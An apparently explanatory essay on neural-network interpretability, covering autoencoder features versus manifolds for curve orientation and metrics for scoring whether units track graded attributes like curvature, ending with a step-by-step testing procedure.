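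They then collected activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B for sentences that varied in one respect, such as a year, an age or a temperature. These activations formed smooth lines and loops. Moving an activation along the path from one day of the week to the next changed the model's answers gradually, so the geometry affects what the model does.

Five kinds of sparse autoencoder all needed many more features to reconstruct each of these manifolds than the manifold has dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at one of the last-digit features could reasonably label it "years ending in 7" and miss that it belongs to a scale.

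Bhalla and colleagues also compared the features that different autoencoders learned. The directions matched only weakly across autoencoders, but the positions they gave to points along a particular manifold agreed closely. This suggests that the scale is a property of the language model and that where it is divided depends on the autoencoder.

To find features that share a scale without labels, they fitted a model from physics to record which features are active together:

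p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active overall. After allowing for all the other features, Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A captured manifold should give mostly positive values of Jᵢⱼ, a shattered one strongly negative values, and a diluted one a mixture.

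This method separated groups of features from three known manifolds well, as did a simpler measure of how often features were active together. Comparing the features' directions didn't work, perhaps because features that together cover one circle can still have directions at right angles to each other. This happens in the eight-feature example if each feature is a separate unit.

### One block for all curve orientations

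In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve units and Gorton's features both give a fractured view of a single manifold. They replaced the autoencoder's separate directions with blocks, which are fixed groups of directions that switch on or off together. While a block is on, the activation along each of its directions can take any value, positive or negative.

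In the version used for InceptionV1, the directions within each block are perpendicular. The method calculates how far the layer's activations extend along each direction, then keeps the blocks with the greatest overall strength and sets the rest to zero. A block with two directions could store the 20° curve from the first example as (7.8, 2.8). The length of this pair, 8.3, indicates how strongly a curve is present, and its angle gives the orientation.

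Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions, far more than it takes to represent a simple circle. When they showed the network drawings of curves at every orientation, one block was active for all of them, and its output traced a single closed loop.

They then used Fourier analysis to describe the loop's shape. This splits the response into waves, called harmonics, that complete one, two, three or more cycles as the curve turns through 360°. The first harmonic distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats after 180°, so it is the same for arcs that bulge in opposite directions, and the third repeats after 120°. The table shows each harmonic's percentage of the variation. The last row is calculated from the eight invented features, not taken from the paper.

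| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's output | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Eight invented features | 42 | 30 | 17 | 8 |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the variation in the block's output. As a control, Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced everything else with an equal amount of random noise, and passed the result through the same block. The higher harmonics almost vanished, so they must come from the network, not from the block or the analysis.

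Fel and colleagues interpret the harmonics as a more basic code that the curve units read from. For example, they suggest that units that respond equally to opposite arcs are reading the second harmonic. But the last row of the table shows that a ring of eight ordinary tuned features has nearly the same harmonics as the network's response. Any set of fairly narrow tuning curves spaced around a circle will produce them, so they don't show whether the loop or the tuned units are more basic.

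The harmonics help explain why an autoencoder might learn so many curve features. Each harmonic needs two dimensions, so the first three need six. At two features per dimension, an autoencoder could use about a dozen features for curve orientation without dividing the loop further.

The other evidence for blocks comes from synthetic data in which each point was the sum of points from four known shapes. Single blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for the best features of an ordinary autoencoder. The data were built to match the assumptions behind blocks, so the result mainly shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

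A fairer comparison used DINOv3, a recent image model trained without labels. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their values and the remaining error. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions in the version used for InceptionV1. In a version with fewer constraints, the best size was between one and three, where a block size of one is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

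DINOv3 also has a block that follows a measured graded attribute. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around them, then searched for blocks whose output varied with the lighting. The strength of one block followed the amount of sunlight on the object, for every object and at every sun height. Coincidence is unlikely because the match was consistent across all twelve objects, although some agreement is expected after such a search.

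For curves, the published analysis follows orientation. It doesn't establish whether the same block also records how sharply a curve bends.

### Does the division lie in the network or in the tool?

Fel and colleagues say that the large number of curve features is an artifact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. The evidence for this is fairly good for learned features. The autoencoder's penalty rewards extra features between existing ones, and changing the penalty's strength changes how a unit splits. In Llama, the features vary between autoencoders while the manifold stays much the same.

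*Structuring Sparsity* also applies the argument to the ten original curve units, but it is harder to apply there. These units are the network's own output channels, not the product of an autoencoder, and the next layer's weights connect to each one individually. Training InceptionV1 did divide orientation among units, however the loop is best described.

Those units are also a usable code, since *Curve Circuits* derives the algorithm for its hand-built version from the weights between individual units. A tuned feature is easy to describe and check, too. A person can confirm that a feature responds to "curves that bulge to the upper left" by looking at pictures, while 16 coordinates need further analysis before anyone can interpret them. But even when an account in terms of units succeeds, one in terms of a loop could be equally accurate and shorter.

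Training autoencoders of different sizes from different random starts could help decide between the two positions. If they keep finding curve features at the same orientations, the divisions probably reflect something in the network. If the preferred orientations instead shift from run to run, and their number keeps growing with dictionary size, the divisions probably come from the autoencoders.

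Another test is to move the activations gradually round the loop and see how later layers respond. Smooth changes in those layers, including between the preferred orientations, would suggest a continuous variable, while sudden changes at particular angles would suggest separate features. Bhalla and colleagues made such interventions in Llama, and Fel and colleagues made them in an image generator, but the question about InceptionV1's curves is still open.

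Results from other groups would also help, because the three studies of manifolds from 2025 and 2026 all come from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators and share several authors.

### What a one-feature, one-label score reports

Network Dissection would give much the same result whichever position is right. Suppose curves cover 8% of all pixels, with orientations spread evenly. A dataset could label them all "curve", or it could use eight names, each for a 45° range of orientations and so covering 1% of the pixels. If only the strongest 0.5% of activations count, the idealised IoUs are as follows.

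| | Label "curve" | Best of eight orientation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned feature centred on a label | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Tuned feature midway between two labels | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| One coordinate of a block, centred on a label | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Overall strength of a block | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With the single label, the feature in every row counts as a curve detector, and the score doesn't show that the tuned features cover different orientations. Using eight labels makes the tuned features look like eight unrelated concepts, although together they represent any angle in between.

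The method does no better with the block, which has no single activation to score, so somebody has to choose one. Using the block's overall strength discards orientation. One of its coordinates may vary over the entire circle, but the threshold keeps only the highest values, which all come from a narrow range of angles, so the coordinate gets the same score and label as a tuned feature. Rotating the block's axes would change that label without changing what the block represents.

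The number of detectors is just as ambiguous. An autoencoder that divided the circle among 24 features instead of eight would have three times as many curve detectors, although the network would be the same. Similarly, the 37 ResNet units that Network Dissection matched to "airplane" could be near-copies of one another, or each could cover a different range of sizes or viewing angles.

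## Choosing a score that registers degree

IoU gives a ramp unit and a smooth switch unit the same score at any threshold, so testing whether a unit tracks an attribute's degree requires a different score. Several alternatives use the whole range of activation, but they measure different things, so a unit that scores well on one can score zero on another.

### Five scores for the same artificial units

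Suppose an attribute has values spread evenly from 0 to 1 over a set of images, and five artificial units respond as follows:

- Ramp: the activation equals the attribute.
- Smooth switch: the activation climbs steeply around 0.5, following the S-shaped formula with a width of 0.02.
- Narrow switch: the activation is 1 for the top 0.5% of values and 0 for the rest.
- Tuned: the activation rises in a straight line to a peak at 0.5 and falls back in the same way.
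- Unrelated: the activation is random.

The scores in the table are calculated, not measured.

| Unit | IoU with "top 10%" | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correlation ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Smooth switch | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Narrow switch | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Tuned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Unrelated | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

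Correlation here means Pearson correlation, the covariance of attribute and activation divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 or −1 if the points lie on a straight line. For a flat switch that is on for the top fraction p of values, it equals √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.12 for the narrow switch.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank before computing the correlation. Any response that always rises with the attribute scores 1, so the score is suitable for testing whether a unit's activation rises with the attribute, but not whether it rises at a constant rate.

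Both correlations are 0 for the tuned unit, because the rise on one side of the peak cancels the fall on the other. The attribute nevertheless determines this unit's activation completely. The correlation ratio detects that:

η² = variance of the average activation at each attribute value / total variance of the activation

η² is 1 for all four units that depend on the attribute, whatever the shape of their response. In real images, other attributes also affect the activation, so η² is the share of the activation's variance associated with this attribute. A high η² is a reason to examine the shape of the response.

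Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the attribute. The table divides each into ten bins of equal width, so a unit whose activation fully determines the attribute's bin scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The tuned unit scores one bit less because each activation fits two attribute values, one on either side of the peak. If each activation bin instead held the same number of images, only the ranking of activations would matter, and the smooth switch would also score 3.3 bits.

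Fitting a curve gives more detail than any of these numbers. For the tuned unit, a straight line explains none of the variance, while a quadratic explains 94% and also gives the position of the peak.

All of these scores depend on which images the experimenter uses. If half of the images came from the top 0.5% of the scale, the narrow switch's correlation would rise from 0.12 to 0.78, even though the unit itself would not change.

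### Which metrics notice wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of such scores in 2025, covering 18 metrics. They reduce nearly every existing evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. List a holds the unit's activations, and list c holds values for the concept, such as 1 where an annotator found a dog and 0 elsewhere. A metric is then any function of a and c.

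Evaluations differ in their metric, the source of their concept values, their probe dataset, and whether each entry represents a whole image or a single pixel. Network Dissection and the human check on its labels can both be described in these terms, and they use different metrics.

The missing-labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding wrong ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests, and Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

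These definitions of precision and recall are the reverse of those in the discussion of curve detectors, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the activation. "Active" means the activation is above a chosen cut-off. The table gives results for real units in vision and language models, including the share of units whose score fell.

| Metric | Definition | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes | Score on known units |
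|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson's, as above | 99% | 100% | Yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine | Correlation without subtracting the averages | 99% | 99% | Yes | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | Area under the plot of precision against recall as the cut-off on c varies | 96% | 99% | Yes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 94% | 100% | Yes | 0.81 |
| IoU | Inputs with both / inputs with either | 94% | 100% | Yes | 0.81 |
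| Precision | Share of inputs with the concept that are active | 46% | 100% | No | 0.80 |
| AUC | Chance that c is higher for an active input than for an inactive one | 95% | 59% | No | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that a is higher for an input with the concept than for one without | 53% | 100% | No | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | Average a with the concept minus average a without | 60% | 99% | No | 0.70 |
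| Recall | Share of active inputs that have the concept | 99% | 0% | No | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's, as above | 64% | 49% | No | 0.09 |

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images contain a concept, and a unit is active on exactly those. If 100 of the 99,900 inactive images are then wrongly labeled as containing the concept, the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. The AUC drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because the wrong labels affect so few of the inactive images.

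F1 and IoU have the same score in the last column because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so they always rank labels in the same order. That column comes from units whose correct label is already known, mostly final-layer units that stand for a class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a label and again used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairings scored above the wrong ones. A perfect metric would get 1 and random guessing about 0.

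Correlation ranked first on average. The continuous metrics did somewhat better, possibly because thresholding discards information and no single threshold suits every unit. However, final-layer units may differ from the hidden units people usually want to explain.

Oversampling strong responses makes even correlation unreliable. When half of the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations, as is common with language models, its score fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. The narrow switch benefits from the same kind of sampling.

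Cosine passes both tests, but it is sensitive to a constant shift in the activations. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of bird-concept units lowered cosine's score on known labels from 0.90 to 0.04 in the study's table (the text gives different figures for the drop), while no other metric changed. Cosine can also be high for a unit that carries no information about a graded attribute. A unit that always outputs 1 has a cosine of 0.87 with an attribute spread evenly from 0 to 1.

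The study tested no graded concepts. Its two label tests used only yes/no labels, such as ImageNet classes, bird features and particular words. Some of the comparisons on known units used values between 0 and 1 from a model that matches images with text, but these were estimated probabilities that a class was present. The study therefore doesn't show which metric is best for curvature or size, and its result for rank correlation probably doesn't apply to them. For simulated units, rank correlation passed both tests when a concept appeared in at least 10% of inputs, and failed only for concepts in 1% or fewer. An attribute with a different value in every image has no large group of tied zeros to dominate the ranking, though the problem would return if most images contained no curve.

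The scheme can handle degree without any change, since c can hold measured curvatures. A natural third test would be to replace the measured values with "high" and "low" and check that a ramp unit's score falls. Correlation would drop from 1 to 0.87. IoU wouldn't change if "high" meant above 0.5, because the study's version already rounds every concept value to 0 or 1 at that threshold.

### Scores without segmentation masks

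Several newer methods don't need outlines and at first seem better suited to graded responses. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each of 20,000 common words fits each probe image. It averages the unit's activation map for each image into one number, then picks the word whose scores across the images are most similar to the unit's activations.

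The result depends heavily on what "similar" means. Plain cosine did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best of the four measures they tried, SoftWPMI, builds on

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where t is the word and B is the set of images that activate the unit most. The second term penalises words that fit almost any image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The "soft" part is that an image can belong to B to a degree. Even so, the score concentrates on the strongest responses.

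Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect is missed by looking only at its highest activations. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total impact on average. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

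Their alternative predicts the whole range of activation from a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

a(x) ≈ Σ wᵢ · P(concept i is in image x)

In one unit, snow and skiing accounted for the high activations and dog-like animals for lower ones. A label based only on the top images would miss the animals. On held-out ImageNet images, the best version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. Some advantage is expected, since the weights are fitted to predict activations and the other methods give only one label per unit.

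The concept values are still probabilities of presence. But nothing prevents an experimenter from putting a measured quantity s in their place:

a(x) ≈ w₀ + w₁s + w₂s²

The squared term allows for a tuned response, one that peaks at a particular value of the attribute. This formula predicts one unit's activation from the attribute, which is closer to what "this unit tracks curvature" means than predicting the attribute from the units, as regression concept vectors do.

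In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) check a unit's label by generating pictures from it with a text-to-image model and comparing the unit's average activation on those pictures with its average on ordinary photographs. They report an AUC (the inverse kind in the table above) and the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs. For output units of four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct label and between 0.44 and 0.49 with a random one.

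If the generated pictures all showed the top 10% of an attribute and the photographs covered the whole scale, the AUC would be 0.95 for both the ramp and the smooth switch. The scaled difference in means would be 1.56 for the ramp and 1.04 for the switch. This score therefore depends on the shape of the response, but a noisy ramp could also score 1.04.

Images generated from text prompts have other drawbacks here. Kopf and colleagues warn that image generators may struggle with abstract descriptions such as "white objects", and they found lower scores in early layers, where simple visual properties matter most. A prompt also can't set a curvature to 0.7, as a drawing can. Both of Kopf and colleagues' scores fail the missing-labels test in the 2025 comparison, so they may not penalize a label that is too narrow.

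### Scores built for continuous factors

Research on disentangled representations aims to train a network with a small set of outputs, each encoding one factor of the image, such as an object's size or position. The field has used measured attributes from the start, often testing on computer-generated images, for which every factor has a known value. Three of its standard scores could be applied to convolutional units.

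The mutual information gap (MIG) takes the two units with the most information about a factor v and compares them:

MIG = [I(v; best unit) − I(v; second-best unit)] / H(v)

Here I is mutual information and H(v) is the total uncertainty about the factor v. The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score also subtracts the second-best unit's score from the best unit's, but for a continuous factor it scores each unit by the R² of a straight-line prediction of the factor from that unit alone.

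In a layer with only the ramp and the tuned unit from the first table, the MIG would be (3.3 − 2.3)/3.3, or 0.30. The SAP would be 1, because a linear fit on the tuned unit explains none of the attribute's variance. If the layer had a second ramp, both scores would be 0, even though two units would track the attribute perfectly. A low score can therefore mean that no unit tracks the attribute or that several do.

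The third score, DCI, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, one trains a model to predict each factor from all the units and records how important each unit is to the prediction. Disentanglement is high if a unit matters for only one factor, completeness is high if only one unit matters for predicting a factor, and informativeness is the accuracy of the prediction.

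Completeness comes from the shares pᵢ of the total importance that each of D units has:

C = 1 + Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ / log D

In a layer with 256 units, an attribute that depends on one unit has a completeness of 1. If two units share it equally, as A and B share curvature in the earlier example, completeness is 0.875, and if 16 units share it equally, completeness is 0.5. The pair A and B would have perfect informativeness. DCI separates how well a layer represents an attribute from how many units the layer uses to represent it, which a one-unit score can't do. But the shares mean little unless the experimenter first puts all the activations on a common scale.

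Applying these scores to convolutional units takes more than a list of labels:

- Each unit needs one number per image. For size, the activation at a fixed point inside the object may be better than the map's average.
- Each image needs a measured value for the attribute, and disentanglement needs values for the other factors too.
- The factors should vary independently, which they rarely do in photographs.
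- Mutual information needs plenty of images. With ten bins for each variable and only 300 images, a completely unrelated unit would appear to carry about 0.2 bits.

Convolutional layers also have hundreds of units, many of them near-copies of each other, so the gap between the two best units will often be small. Informativeness and completeness are more useful for these layers than MIG or SAP, which measure that gap.

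### A procedure for testing one unit

No single score is enough to show that a unit tracks the curvature of edges, but a sequence of checks can rule out most ways the claim could be wrong.

1. State the claim so that a measurement could contradict it. "The activation rises with curvature between 0.2 and 0.8, at every orientation" is a claim of this kind, and "the unit detects curvature" isn't. The claim also settles the score: correlation for a steady rise, rank correlation for any rise, a fitted curve or mutual information for a tuned response. If the choice of score changes after the results are in, or any result would have counted as support, the claim was too vague.

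2. Obtain values, not names. A drawing program can set the curvature, or someone can measure it from outlines. A model's confidence in the phrase "sharply curved" is not a substitute. It is worth measuring some images twice, because errors in the measurement limit every later score. If repeated measurements have a correlation of only 0.64, even a perfect ramp can't be expected to exceed √0.64, or 0.8. Values that pile up at two or three numbers are another warning, since they are probably names in disguise.

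3. Hold correlated attributes fixed. With drawn stimuli this means varying curvature while contrast, length and position stay the same. With photographs, the experimenter can compare images that match in these respects, or compute a partial correlation, which removes the straight-line effect of another attribute z:

   r(a, s given z) = [r(a, s) − r(a, z) · r(s, z)] / √[(1 − r(a, z)²)(1 − r(s, z)²)]

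Suppose a unit's activation correlates at 0.54 with curvature and 0.9 with contrast, and the two attributes correlate at 0.6 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation between activation and curvature, controlling for contrast, is 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0, so contrast explains the whole apparent effect of curvature. When a score falls to zero after controlling for another attribute, it is a sign that the unit was tracking something other than the attribute being scored.

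4. Plot the tuning curve before trusting a summary of it. A correlation of 0.9 could come from a noisy ramp or from a clean switch. The plot should cover the range in the claim, with enough images in every part of it. Trouble shows up as two flat clusters where the claim predicts a slope, or as a curve that changes shape when the orientation or position changes.

5. Compare the unit with a combination of units, on held-out images. Without the combination, there is no way to know whether the unit carries the attribute or only a small part of it. As in *Net2Vec*, the images for choosing the unit and fitting the weights should be separate from those for scoring. Oikarinen and Weng, for example, used 70% of their images for fitting, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final scores.

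*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) illustrates both parts of this step with units from a fully connected layer. Three units labeled "skyscraper" were each active on 52–70% of images without a skyscraper, but all three were active together on only 29% of them. The held-out check was less reassuring for a "buffet" unit, which exceeded a fifth of its maximum activation on 12% of web-search pictures without a buffet and on 26% of such pictures in a different set of photographs. A large drop in quality between image sets means that the estimate was specific to the first set. A combination that does worse than its own best unit, as in *Net2Vec*, is also a bad sign.

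6. Report a random baseline. With 100 images, the best of 256 unrelated units will typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, with any attribute. Shuffling the measured values, as in the albatross experiment, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search, shows what chance alone would give. An untrained network with the same design is a useful second baseline. If either baseline comes close to the real score, the result is not evidence that the trained unit tracks the attribute.

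7. Test by intervention. There are two things to change. Changing the curvature in an image and leaving the rest alone tests whether curvature causes the response. Changing the activation tests whether the network uses it. For the latter, an experimenter can adapt a score that Oikarinen and Weng use for their explanations, replacing the unit's activation in each image with the value that the tuning curve predicts:

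   score = 1 − (total change in loss with predicted activations) / (total change in loss with the unit's average activation)

If replacing the unit's activations with their average changes the loss by 50 in total, and replacing them with the tuning curve's predictions changes it by only 10, the score is 0.8, and the curve captures most of what the network gets from the unit on those images. High scores are hard to reach. In the last block of a ResNet-50, weighted sums of concepts averaged 0.07, and single labels from three earlier methods averaged about 0.02 or less. The denominator, which is the change in loss from using the average, also needs checking. If it is close to zero, the network makes little use of the unit's variation on these images, however smooth the tuning curve is.
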